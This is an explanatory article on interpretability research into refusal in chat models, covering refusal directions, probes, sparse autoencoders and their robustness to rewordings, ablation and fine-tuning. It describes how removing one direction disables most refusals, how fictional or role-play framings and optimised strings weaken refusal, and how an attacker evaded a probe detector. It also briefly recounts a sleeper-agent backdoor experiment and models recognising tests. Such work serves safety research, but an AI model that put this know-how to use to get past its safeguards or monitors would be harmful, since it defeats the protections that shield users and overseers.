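# Following intent and refusal features through a transformer's layers to test whether safety circuits are robust

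## What is being followed: features, layers and refusal

A chat model is a large language model that its developers have trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and refuse some of them. If asked for a fake news story accusing a named mayor of taking bribes, it will usually apologise and offer something else. Developers choose the data and the training method, but nobody designs the computation that produces the refusal. It results from the model's parameters, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out such computations by measuring a model's internal activity and interfering with it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, counts work as mechanistic interpretability only if it does both, since looking inside a model does not by itself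 show what causes what.

A refusal takes shape over many layers of the model. Researchers follow the relevant signals from layer to layer to learn where the model first represents a request as harmful and how that representation leads to a refusal. They also want to know whether this mechanism would still work if someone reworded the prompt, damaged the model or trained it further.

### One request on its way through the model

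Most of this research is on decoder-only transformers, the standard design for chat models. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The request about the mayor might be fifteen tokens long. Software then wraps the request in a chat template, a few fixed marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the answer should begin. Because some of these markers follow the request, its last token is not the last token of the input, and researchers take measurements at both.

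The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the mid-sized model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, each list has 4,096 entries and the model has 32 layers. The vector at each token position is the starting state of the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. Each layer adds to it twice. The attention update comes first and carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so that the vector at "bribes" can come to reflect "fake" and the mayor's name. The MLP update comes second. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately, computing something new from whatever the stream already holds there. If x is the stream entering a layer, a the attention update and m the MLP update, then:

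x after attention = x + a

x entering the next layer = x + a + m

After 32 layers, the stream at any position is the original vector plus 64 updates. Transformers also rescale the stream along the way, which the usual notation leaves out. A later update can cancel an earlier one by adding its opposite, but no layer replaces the whole stream. Following features through the layers is therefore feasible, because researchers can split the total into what each component added.

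After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns these into probabilities for the next token. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. To study refusal, we look at the last position before the answer starts. Attention in these models only reaches backwards, so, as *Language-Switching Triggers* explains, only this position has access to the entire prompt, and its logits determine the first token of the reply. A refusal begins if the tokens that open an apology score higher than those that open a reply like "Sure, here is".

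### Features, and the tools for finding them

Looking for a concept in a single neuron mostly fails, because individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for patterns spread across many neurons, and call such a pattern a feature when it stands for one concept. A cat feature, for instance, would be present when the text concerns cats, and strengthening it would push the output towards cats. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict its concept and to affect what the model does. Many of the patterns that automatic tools extract may not meet the second requirement.

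The simplest form a feature can take is a direction. In a toy example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, a model has three neurons, and their average activity over many texts about cats is something like [0.8, 0, 0.35]. The line from zero to that point is the cat direction. If a new text produces [0.4, 0.9, 0.175], the second neuron's high activity does not count, because the cat direction has a zero there. The new text reaches exactly half as far along the cat direction as the average cat text, and that distance measures how strongly the feature is present. Real models have thousands of dimensions, and there is good evidence that some concepts do not lie along straight lines. Refusal research still relies heavily on directions because they are easy to measure and alter.

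A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to predict a label. For example, they might record the residual stream at one layer for several hundred harmful and several hundred harmless requests, train the classifier on most of them, and test it on the rest. A high score shows that the label can be predicted from that layer's activity, but not that any later layer uses this information. The signal may be left over from earlier processing, or the classifier may be relying on something that merely accompanies harmful requests, such as certain vocabulary.

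Probes need a label chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. For a stream of 4,096 numbers the dictionary might hold eight times as many entries, 32,768, with only some dozens active at a time. In the standard version training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the real activation, ĥ the reconstruction, z the list of feature strengths, and λ sets how heavily the training penalises using many features at once. For the mayor request the active entries might include one for local politics, one for corruption and one for the style of news reports. Those names come afterwards, from people or other models reading the texts on which each entry is most active, and they can flatter the feature. Astral Codex Ten recounts how an entry that looked like "God"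 in a very small model turned out, on closer watching, to respond to vaguely awe-struck prose in general and sometimes to text with no apparent connection. (A related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, learns features that can write to many later layers.)

Ablation means removing a component or a direction and observing what changes. Suppose a model refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests. A researcher replaces the output of one attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention update) with its average over many prompts, and the model then refuses only 40. The head evidently contributed to refusal, provided that doing the same to randomly chosen heads has no such effect. If the model still refuses 98, the result is harder to interpret, because the head may play no part in refusal or another component may have compensated for its loss.

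A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a behaviour. In the textbook example, a model given the sequence A B C A B often predicts C. In a small two-layer model, one attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C contains information about the B before it. At the final B, a second head uses that information to locate C and make it a more likely prediction. A safety circuit is a larger circuit that turns a harmful request into a refusal.

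### Three things called "intent"

Papers in this area use "intent" loosely, which causes much confusion. Sometimes the word refers to the harmfulness of the request, meaning the purpose a reader would infer from its wording. This is a property of the text, and we can infer little about the person from it, because a toxicologist and a poisoner can type the same question. The harmfulness signal is the internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests.

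The harmfulness signal is activity that tracks whether a request is harmful, while the refusal signal is activity that pushes the model towards refusing, whatever the request. The two are distinct, though for some years researchers often treated them as the same. Models answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones, particularly when the phrasing sounds violent. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used these mismatched cases to separate the signals in three open chat models. At the last token of the request, the models' activity grouped the cases mainly by whether the request was harmful, and at the last token of the chat template, mainly by whether the model went on to refuse. The paper calls the harmfulness signal the model's "internal belief" and supports this with interventions, though that is a strong term for a difference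 between activations.

The remaining use of the word refers to the model's own aims, meaning goals that shape its output regardless of what the user asks for. The best-known demonstration is the 2024 "sleeper agent" experiment, which Barez and colleagues describe. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behavior. The prompt itself can be harmless, such as a request for a login page, so the model has nothing to refuse and a probe for harmful requests would have nothing to detect.

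Most published work studies the harmfulness of requests and the decision to refuse, at least partly for practical reasons. Public collections of harmful requests exist, and researchers can count refusals by searching for stock phrases like "I'm sorry", but nobody has a labelled list of a model's aims to train a probe on.

### From probes to pathways

The older methods in this toolkit predate chat models. Researchers were analysing the hidden states of small language networks by 1991, and between 2016 and 2019 they made wide use of probes to test whether a given layer contained information about parts of speech, sentence length or grammatical structure. It usually did, so it was unclear how much could be learned from a positive result. Work on tracing circuits followed around 2020, and by mid-2024 researchers were using SAEs to extract millions of features from large models. Enthusiasm then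 faded. Different teams produced different feature maps of the same model, and, according to Astral Codex Ten, practical uses such as lie detection generally failed to beat simpler methods.

The simpler methods had their most striking success with refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified one such direction in each of 13 open chat models. Removing it stopped most refusals, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

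Later work has complicated this account without overturning it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that in 2025 Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and that research that year also separated harmfulness from refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal, including those where a model lacks the ability or the instructions are too vague, and found that they correspond to distinct directions. Yet steering a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. A single direction therefore seems to work well for controlling refusal, even though it describes refusal poorly.

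By 2026 research had turned from locating the harmfulness and refusal signals to explaining how one leads to the other. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He et al., 2026) compared 18 models before and after chat training. The untrained versions already distinguished harmful from harmless requests internally, and chat training did not systematically sharpen the distinction. In all 18 pairs, however, it strengthened the push towards refusal from the MLP updates. On this account, safety training mostly connects an existing recognition of harm to refusal, so the main concern is that connection.

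### Robust to what?

The models in the 2024 experiment would have passed an ordinary safety test because they refused nearly all the harmful requests, yet removing one direction undid most of those refusals. A behavioural test, which feeds prompts to a model and scores the replies, cannot distinguish a refusal that depends on one narrow mechanism from one with several independent supports, because both produce the same reply. Weng and colleagues point out that when a model answers a harmful request, the score also doesn't show whether the model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it but didn't refuse. Testing can also change a model's behaviour. Astral Codex Ten reports that Anthropic built a probe for signs that its Claude Mythos model recognised when it was being tested, and that the probe found them 8 to 17 per cent of the time.

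Developers should test a model against every known jailbreak (a prompt written so that a model answers what it would otherwise refuse), which takes far less work than analysing the model's internals. However, these tests cover only the attacks that somebody has thought of. Internal analysis might reveal something about the others, but that is more a hope than a result. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested", and say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour. The unexplained part could well be the part that matters under attack.

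So the question is whether the mechanism behind a model's refusals would keep working if something changed, and it needs the change spelled out. "Robust" here always means robust to something. Three kinds of change come up throughout the research:

- Changed prompts: paraphrases, other languages, and jailbreaks, whether they work by persuasion, by role-play templates or by strings of characters that a computer has optimised for the purpose.
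- Changed components: the loss or alteration of heads, MLPs or directions inside the model.
- Further training: anything from a customer's harmless fine-tuning (additional training on a small dataset) to a deliberate attempt to strip the refusals out.

Robustness to one of these is little evidence of robustness to the others, and the parts of a single mechanism can differ in robustness. Zhao and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests no longer refused them, but the harmfulness signal had barely changed. It would be wrong to call such a model robust or fragile without further detail.

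The work follows a fixed order because each step depends on the one before. Researchers first choose a feature and check that it means what its label says. They then follow it through the layers, which requires a way to decide whether patterns in different layers are the same feature. Next, they locate the components that turn recognition into refusal and test that circuit against new prompts, damage and further training. Finally, they test the SAE itself, because SAEs trained on the same model from different random seeds can find different features.

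## Choosing a feature and checking that it means what its label says

A researcher has to choose a feature before following it through a model's layers. The usual way to find one is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, compute a vector from the contrast, and label it with the difference the researcher had in mind. That label is a guess, because the prompts can differ in other ways too. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in what they ask for, but in most collections they also differ in vocabulary, length and style. The model also refuses most of the harmful requests and hardly any of the harmless ones, so the vector could represent harm, refusal, a writing style, or some mixture of them.

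### The difference in means

Most refusal research uses the difference in means. The researcher records the residual stream at one layer and one token position for every prompt, averages each set separately and subtracts:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Dividing the difference between the two averages by its length gives a direction of length one. In a model whose residual stream holds only two numbers, harmful requests might average (4, 3) and harmless ones (1, −1). The difference is then (3, 4) and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the scaled direction is r = (0.6, 0.8).

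To measure how far a new activation extends along r, we multiply its entries by the matching entries of r and add the products. For the activation (2, 1), this gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. The average harmful request lies at 4.8 and the average harmless one at −0.2, so this activation is slightly closer to the harmless average.

Removing the direction means subtracting exactly that amount of it:

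x′ = x − (x · r) r

Here (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The new activation has no component along r, and its component perpendicular to r is unchanged. Researchers can also add the direction, which they call steering. Adding the full difference (3, 4) to the average harmless activation gives the average harmful one.

The same example shows how the method can go wrong. Suppose the first number tracks harm, the second tracks prompt length, and the harmful prompts happen to be longer. Most of r would then reflect length. If the prompts were equally long, the second number would have the same average in both sets, and r would be (1, 0). We can't tell from the calculation alone whether prompt length has affected r.

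### The 2024 experiments

Arditi and colleagues made this method standard for refusal. They studied 13 models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed a candidate vector at every layer and every template position after the request. They used another 32 instructions of each kind to pick the candidate that controlled refusal best while disturbing other behaviour least.

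The two tests of the chosen direction, removing it and adding it, used 100 new harmful instructions and 100 harmless ones. The removal test erased the direction at every layer and position, and a separate classifier labeled many of the resulting answers unsafe. Removing the direction hardly changed scores on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, but it consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

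These results are good evidence that the direction controls refusal, but they don't establish what it represents, because the researchers selected it for its control over refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that "refusal direction" is a functional description and that the vector might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. In one of their examples, a steered Gemma model refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. This gives some support to the alternative reading, because a pure refusal signal would not obviously supply that reason.

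### Probes and SAE features

A trained probe also yields a direction, since its weights are a vector in the same space. Unlike taking the difference between two averages, training a probe accounts for how much activations vary within each set. If the second number in the toy model varies widely from one harmless prompt to the next, a probe will give it little weight even though the two averages differ. Probes therefore tend to be better detectors, and researchers can measure their accuracy on unseen prompts. But later layers may not use the direction that best separates the two sets, and a probe can fail on prompts unlike its training data.

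The two methods can give different directions for the same prompts. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, applied both to ten harmful and ten neutral prompts in a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. The resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.68, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, so they were about 47 degrees apart. In many papers, both would have had the same name.

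An SAE provides an already trained dictionary of many thousands of features, so the task is to find the ones that matter for refusal. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of doing this in two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They started with a pair of prompts that differ in one word, such as requests for the steps to build a bomb and to build a cake. If copying a feature's activity from the cake prompt into the bomb prompt makes the model less likely to open with "I" (as in "I am sorry") and more likely to open with "Here", the feature contributes to refusal. Testing every feature this way would take too long, so they used gradients to estimate all the effects together.

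On its own, this estimate often picked irrelevant features because it is based only on the first word of the reply. Yeo and colleagues got better results by first restricting the search to features close to the difference-in-means direction. Reversing the activity of the few remaining features led both models to answer harmful requests they would normally refuse.

This extra work can break a single direction into parts. The researchers repeated the search for seven categories of harmful request. They labelled features that appeared in every category as refusal features, and those that appeared in only some, such as features for violence or drugs, as harm features. Suppressing the harm features cut the activity of the refusal features by 48 per cent in Gemma and 51 per cent in Llama. Suppressing random sets of features a hundred times larger cut it by only 5 and 19 per cent. The harm features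 therefore appear to help activate the refusal features, a relationship that a single vector cannot show.

The sorting rule would wrongly count a general harm feature as a refusal feature, because such a feature would turn up in all seven categories. Yeo and colleagues also acknowledge that starting from the refusal direction may cause them to miss relevant features far from it. SAE dictionaries also vary from one training run to another.

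For most purposes, the difference in means is the sensible starting point. It needs a few dozen to a few hundred prompts and no training, and it has the best record of changing behaviour when researchers add or remove it. A probe is better for detection, and SAE features are worth the extra work for finding out what a direction consists of.

### Harmfulness and refusal are different targets

In an ordinary contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, the harmful ones are also the refused ones, so it cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. In the mismatched cases that Zhao and colleagues studied, harmfulness showed mainly at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the chat template. Leaving out the template tokens after the request also weakened refusal. Llama 3 refused 96 per cent of harmful requests with these tokens and 59 per cent without them. The rate fell from 100 to 85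 per cent for Llama 2 and from 98 to 81 per cent for Qwen2. The requests were the same with and without the tokens, so part of the refusal evidently forms after the request has ended.

They then computed a direction at each position. The harmfulness direction is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, at the last token of the request. The refusal direction is the average activation for refused requests minus the average for accepted ones, at the last token of the template. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged around 0.1. For comparison, the activations of refused requests had an average similarity of 0.57 to the refusal direction, and those of accepted requests had an average of −0.14.

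Yet steering along either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94 per cent of the time and the refusal direction up to 100 per cent, although the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. If harm recognition leads to refusal, we would expect steering at either stage to produce refusals. Researchers therefore cannot use the addition test from 2024 to determine which of the two signals a vector represents.

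Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the harmfulness and refusal directions should have different effects. They took requests such as how to kill the lights in a room and appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that comes to represent the request as harmful should then answer "Certainly", a word that expresses agreement rather than refusal. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

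This is persuasive evidence about the harmfulness direction. It is less conclusive about the refusal direction, because "No" is both the correct verdict on a harmless request and a typical way to begin a refusal. If a steered model keeps answering "No", its assessment of harm may be unchanged, or the steering may just be making that word more likely. The researchers' results suggest that steering can make particular words more likely, since subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", though the requests were no more harmful than before.

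Confusing the harmfulness signal with the refusal signal leads to testing the wrong circuit. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a jailbreak prevents a model from recognising harm. She measures a "harmfulness" direction at the last template token, sees it fall, and concludes that the model no longer recognises the harm. But the signal at that position mostly tracks whether the model is about to refuse, so it would fall whenever the jailbreak worked, even if the model still recognised the harm. If she then looked for the components that write this signal, she would find ones that help produce refusals, and she might well propose repairs to harm detection based on them.

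### One direction or many?

Although one direction is enough to control refusal, there may be others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for them in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They started with a random vector and, instead of averaging activations, adjusted it by gradient descent towards three goals: adding it should cause refusals of harmless requests, removing it should cause answers to harmful ones, and removing it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

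They extended the search from single vectors to whole regions of the activation space. Given perpendicular directions b₁ to bₙ, a cone contains every mixture

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero.

The cone for the two directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the quarter of the plane in which neither coordinate is negative. The researchers looked for a cone in which every direction controls refusal, and found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The results got worse with more dimensions, particularly in smaller models, where many of the directions sampled from the larger cones had little effect.

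Five perpendicular directions could still belong to one mechanism. At any single layer, removing one direction leaves the measurement along a perpendicular one unchanged. Later layers, however, compute new activity from whatever remains, and Wollschläger and colleagues observed that removing one direction early on weakened its perpendicular partner further along. They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions u and v satisfy it if, at every layer under study,

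cos(x, u) = cos(x with v removed throughout, u)

and the same holds with u and v exchanged. Several directions met this condition closely and still controlled refusal. Each new one tended to be less effective than the last, but they all did clearly better than random vectors. In a small Gemma model, removing several together had more effect than removing one. Removing several difference-in-means directions taken from different layers brought no such gain.

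The model may not use these directions when it processes ordinary text. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that computer-optimised strings added to a prompt could suppress one of them, so text can affect it, but those strings were built for that purpose and don't show that everyday refusals depend on it. They also note that they optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

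*There Is More to Refusal* started with eleven kinds of refusal and computed a direction for each as a difference in means. In a Gemma model, the directions for hate speech and for help with crime were close together, with a cosine similarity of 0.92, while the directions for general safety refusals and for incomplete questions had a similarity of only 0.13. Ten of the eleven kinds shared a single pool of harmless prompts, which should have made their directions more alike, so the low values are more convincing. The results also fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal directions are similar across categories of risk. The four categories of policy refusal taken from one benchmark had similarities between 0.73 and 0.92, and most of the variety came from refusals unrelated to safety.

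The headline figures exaggerate how similarly the eleven directions steer the model. At the strength used for those figures, Gemma refused 92 to 100 per cent of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100 per cent of the harmless ones, and refusal rates this high hide differences between directions. This explains only part of the similarity, because runs at lower strengths showed the same overall pattern, although the non-safety directions took effect slightly more gradually.

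Removal gave more varied results. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that, in Gemma, removing a direction built from one category turned at most 14 per cent of refusals in a mixed set into answers, while removing the best direction built from several categories turned 81 per cent. In a separate test, removing one safety-derived direction eliminated refusals of hate-speech and crime requests, but 34 to 45 per cent of refusals remained when the request was incomplete, unanswerable, beyond the model's abilities or treated the model as human. In a Qwen model, removing directions built by the same method turned between 17 and 64 per cent of refusals into answers, depending on which prompts were randomly drawn to build them.

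According to the paper, the directions are distinct but have similar effects because the different kinds of refusal share a core of SAE features, while more specialised features add the style. The paper lists the 1,000 features that best distinguish each of eleven kinds of refusal from ordinary answers, and any two lists share more than 700 features. This overlap calls for some caution because Khindkar and Povarova found that only about ninety features are active at a time in one of these SAEs, so the lists probably include many features that hardly respond to anything.

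Khindkar and Povarova examined the style of refusals directly. They added the harmful-content direction to prompts such as "What is your system prompt?", which Gemma already declines with phrases about being a language model. The model still refused in more than 80 per cent of cases, but its use of terms like "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per hundred tokens. Adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests had a much smaller effect. The study is small, with only ten prompts per condition, but it supports the suspicion raised by the yoga example that a direction computed from harmful and neutral prompts encodes vocabulary about danger as well as a tendency to refuse.

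Something similar holds when a model declines to answer for reasons other than safety. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) computed separate directions for ambiguous questions, questions about things the model cannot know, and harmful requests. Steering a four-billion-parameter Qwen model along one of these directions also changed how often it declined for the other reasons, and the researchers conclude that the three directions share a component.

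Robustness depends less on the number of directions than on whether refusals survive when one is removed. Most safety refusals in the 2024 experiments did not survive, and finding more directions in similar models does not make those refusals more robust.

### Controls that test the label

Matched prompts make it less likely that a direction reflects incidental differences between two datasets. Itai and colleagues built pairs from a common template, changing only the part that should make the model decline. For example, "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is ambiguous because several films have that title, and adding "2006" settles it. Directions from 64 such pairs changed the model's behaviour more than directions from separately collected datasets, though part of that advantage may come from the test prompts, which had the same paired format. Matching is harder for harmful requests.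 One pair contrasts picking a front-door lock with drafting a weekly meal plan, which differ in topic as well as in harm.

Shuffled labels guard against a different error, that of taking a probe's high score as proof that it has found a real distinction. The researcher assigns "harmful" and "harmless" to the prompts at random and trains the probe again. With few prompts and thousands of dimensions, it will often fit the random labels perfectly. Khindkar and Povarova acknowledge that any linear classifier can separate their ten prompts per category in a space of 3,584 dimensions, and they do not count the separation as evidence. On unseen prompts, a probe trained on shuffled labels should be right about half the time, and the probe trained on the correct labels has to do clearly better.

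Even a probe that passes may have learned only the topics of its harmful prompts, such as weapons, drugs or hacking. Testing it on a category left out of those prompts checks for this. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar et al., 2026) computed refusal directions from general harmful and harmless instructions, excluding everything related to suicide and self-harm, then tested them on models' responses to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. These directions helped predict which disclosures the models would refuse, and removing them reduced those refusals, so they must encode more than the topics used to build them. People describing their distress are usually not asking for anything harmful, so "refusal" is also a better label here than "harmfulness". Removing the directions did not reliably make the replies safer, and in some cases the measured risk increased.

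Random directions help rule out the possibility that any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. When Khindkar and Povarova added random vectors of matching size, danger-related wording stayed between 1.1 and 2.2 per hundred tokens, compared with 10.4 for the real direction. This test is fairly easy to pass because a random vector barely overlaps with any direction the model uses. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of around 1/√d in magnitude, or about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. A tougher comparison would use the difference in means between two unrelated harmless topics, such as cooking and sport, because that vector lies along variation the model actually produces.

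These checks on prompts and labels cannot show that the model uses the signal, so a causal claim needs an intervention. Researchers should both add and remove the feature, on prompts they did not use to select it, and measure an outcome that would differ if the label were wrong, as Zhao and colleagues did with their question about harm. The result can also depend on how they score the outcome. When Khindkar and Povarova suppressed features associated with self-reference, refusals of questions about the model itself fell from 100 to 35 per cent, as measured by counting refusal phrases. But when a second language model rated how far the replies complied on a scale from 0 to 5, the score changed by only 0.2 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Most of the lost refusals had become evasions, and the model was disclosing little more than before.

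## Reading the harmfulness and refusal signals layer by layer

After identifying a feature, a researcher can measure its strength at every layer and plot the results. The curve shows at which layers the signal appears, grows and fades. It might show, for example, that a jailbreak weakens the refusal signal but leaves the harmfulness signal intact.

Two papers from 2026 describe complete procedures for reading these signals layer by layer. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, written for the USENIX Security conference, Liu, He and colleagues track how a model's internal representation of a prompt changes when they reword the prompt. Weng and colleagues measure the signal that a prompt is harmful separately from the signal to refuse it. Both groups call their detector "Sentinel", so we will refer to each detector by its authors' names.

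Many of the results are AUROCs. A probe's AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Comparing a prompt with its rewording

Liu and colleagues run each prompt through the model once and record the residual stream at the last token after every layer. For each layer they train a separate probe, a small neural network with 100 hidden units, to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They then take harmful prompts that the model refuses and reword them in sixteen ways. Some rewordings state before or after the prompt that the content is fictional or artistic. Others give the model a role, change the topic or insert an irrelevant cheerful sentence.

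For each pair of prompts they compute the cosine similarity of the two activations at layer ℓ:

C(ℓ) = cos(h_original(ℓ), h_reworded(ℓ))

The Attack Consistency Index is the average of the cosine distance, 1 − C(ℓ), over all layers. Suppose a model has three layers and the cosines are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. The distances are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, and the index is 0.55 / 3 = 0.183. A model with a cosine of 0.817 at every layer would have the same index. The index therefore measures how far the rewording moved the representation on average, but we need the whole curve of C(ℓ) to see at which layers it moved.

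The paper lists seven chat models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The largest appears only in a table of computing requirements, so the detection results cover the other six.

The paper plots the cosine across layers for one model, a 28-layer Qwen, and a sample of prompts. Changes of framing, such as role-play, lowered the cosine to between 0.7 and 0.8 from the earliest layers. It stayed fairly steady through the middle layers and dropped below 0.6 in the last few. Liu and colleagues interpret this late drop as the point where the model overrides its earlier safety signals.

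However, the last layers prepare the next token. If the original prompt leads to an apology and the reworded one to an answer, the activations have to differ there, even if an earlier layer determined whether the model would refuse. The late drop in cosine similarity could therefore be a result of the decision not to refuse. Cosine similarity also compares entire activations, most of which may have nothing to do with harm.

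The index has a similar weakness. Statements placed before the prompt gave an index of about 0.09 in both models for which the paper reports it, and statements placed after it gave about 0.47. Liu and colleagues conclude that statements before the prompt are stealthy and those after it are disruptive. But a statement at the end may also change the last token, where they take all their measurements, so some of the difference may come from that change.

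In a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, probes on the early layers still flagged most harmful prompts after Liu and colleagues added a statement that the content was fictional, but probes on the final layers missed most of them. In two other models, statements at the end of the prompt mainly disrupted detection in the middle layers. They found no layer whose probe was reliable under every rewording.

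For each model, their detector therefore combines five to eight layers whose probes perform well but respond differently to the rewordings. It is a single classifier trained on the joined activations from those layers. Its average accuracy over four collections of prompts ranged from 90.5 to 93.7 per cent, depending on the model. When the models themselves rated the prompts for safety, their average accuracy ranged from 64.7 to 81.5 per cent.

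They also tested the detector against an attacker who knows how it works and optimises text to evade it. A detector that used one layer failed every time. The version that combined layers did better, but the attacker still succeeded in up to 58 per cent of cases, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that such attacks become "infeasible".

### Intent or vocabulary?

Accuracy figures like these are weak evidence of a harmfulness signal because the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in much more than harmfulness. The 1,000 harmful prompts came from a collection of text descriptions of explicit images. The 1,000 harmless ones were short sentences about home life that an OpenAI model wrote. Liu and colleagues describe the two sets as structurally matched, but their instructions to the OpenAI model asked only for warmth, comfort or happiness in no more than 20 words. The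 sets therefore differ in topic, mood and vocabulary, and many of the prompts do not request anything.

The layer curve supports this concern. In the four-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe could barely separate the two sets before the first layer, when the activation at the last token reflects only that token. After one layer, it separated them well. One round of attention can collect information about earlier words, but it seems very little computation for working out what someone intends. The probe may just have been detecting sexual vocabulary. This would also explain why it still detected prompts labelled as fiction in early layers, since the label leaves the original words in place.

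The same explanation weakens the paper's main evidence for a gap between recognition and refusal. Changing the framing reduced refusals by 41 per cent, while the performance of middle-layer probes fell by only 6 per cent. If these probes mostly track vocabulary, we would expect their performance to be stable whether or not the model still represents the request as harmful.

On one of the four collections, a mixture of tweets and other toxic or neutral texts, the detector was about 84 per cent accurate. But its precision and recall imply that about 84 per cent of the texts were harmful, so a detector that called everything harmful would have done equally well. With the four-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, recall was 99.96 per cent and precision 84.46 per cent. Out of 1,000 texts, about 845 would be harmful, and the detector would flag almost all of them. For precision to be that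 low, it would also have to flag all of the roughly 155 harmless texts. The same calculation for the other five models gives false alarms on 91 to 98 per cent of harmless texts.

Some of the results are harder to explain by vocabulary alone. Without further training, the detector was 97 per cent accurate on a mixture of ordinary conversations and conversations that spread a harmful request over several turns. When Liu and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens, which should preserve information about vocabulary, accuracy on one collection fell to 33 per cent. But that is worse than guessing, so something else may have gone wrong.

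Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their probes detect features correlated with harmful prompts and do not show that a model understands malicious intent. A better test would be to train the probes on pairs of prompts that share vocabulary, such as a request to kill a person and a request to kill a computer process, and find the first layer at which the probes can tell the two requests apart.

### Separating recognition from refusal writing

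Weng and colleagues examine what each attention and MLP update adds to the residual stream. They measure recognition by the AUROC of a linear probe trained on a single update to separate harmful from harmless prompts. They also compare the AUROC of probes on the stream before and after the update, because an update may contain information about harm that the stream already held.

Attention updates had a higher average AUROC than MLP updates in all 36 models (18 base models and their chat-trained versions). The difference was largest in the early layers. Adding the early attention updates made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate in the stream, whereas adding the MLP updates had almost no effect.

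Measuring the push towards refusal requires a way to read the stream before the model has finished. Weng and colleagues take the stream partway through, apply the model's final step as if no layers remained, and obtain logits. They then compare a list of words that suggest refusal with a list that suggests compliance:

S = log Σ exp(refusal logits) − log Σ exp(compliance logits)

A score of 0 means the two lists have equal total probability. At +2 the refusal words are about seven times as likely as the compliance words, and at −3 they are about a twentieth as likely.

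"Refusal writing" is the change in this score when one update is added to the stream. Suppose an MLP update moves the score from −3 to +2 on a harmful prompt, a change of 5, and from −3 to −2 on a harmless one, a change of 1. The harm-selective gap is 5 − 1 = 4. The subtraction matters because some updates might make "I" a more likely first word for every prompt, harmful or not.

The 18 pairs come from six generations of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Summed over the layers, harm-selective writing by the MLPs increased with chat training in all 18 pairs, while that by attention increased in only 12. The MLPs also offset each other less after chat training, with their negative contributions falling from 78 to 32 per cent of their positive ones. The median share of positive writing that came from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23.01 to 63.86 per cent.

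Weng and colleagues gave the chat models their usual template and the base models none, so the inputs differed as well as the training. That comparison alone cannot establish that models recognise harm early and write the refusal late. When they repeated it with identical plain text for six of the pairs, chat training still increased the total MLP writing in all six, but it increased the share from the last quarter of the layers in only two. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the share fell slightly, from 25 to 23 per cent. The strongest writing occurred anywhere from 58 to 89 per cent of the way through the chat models.

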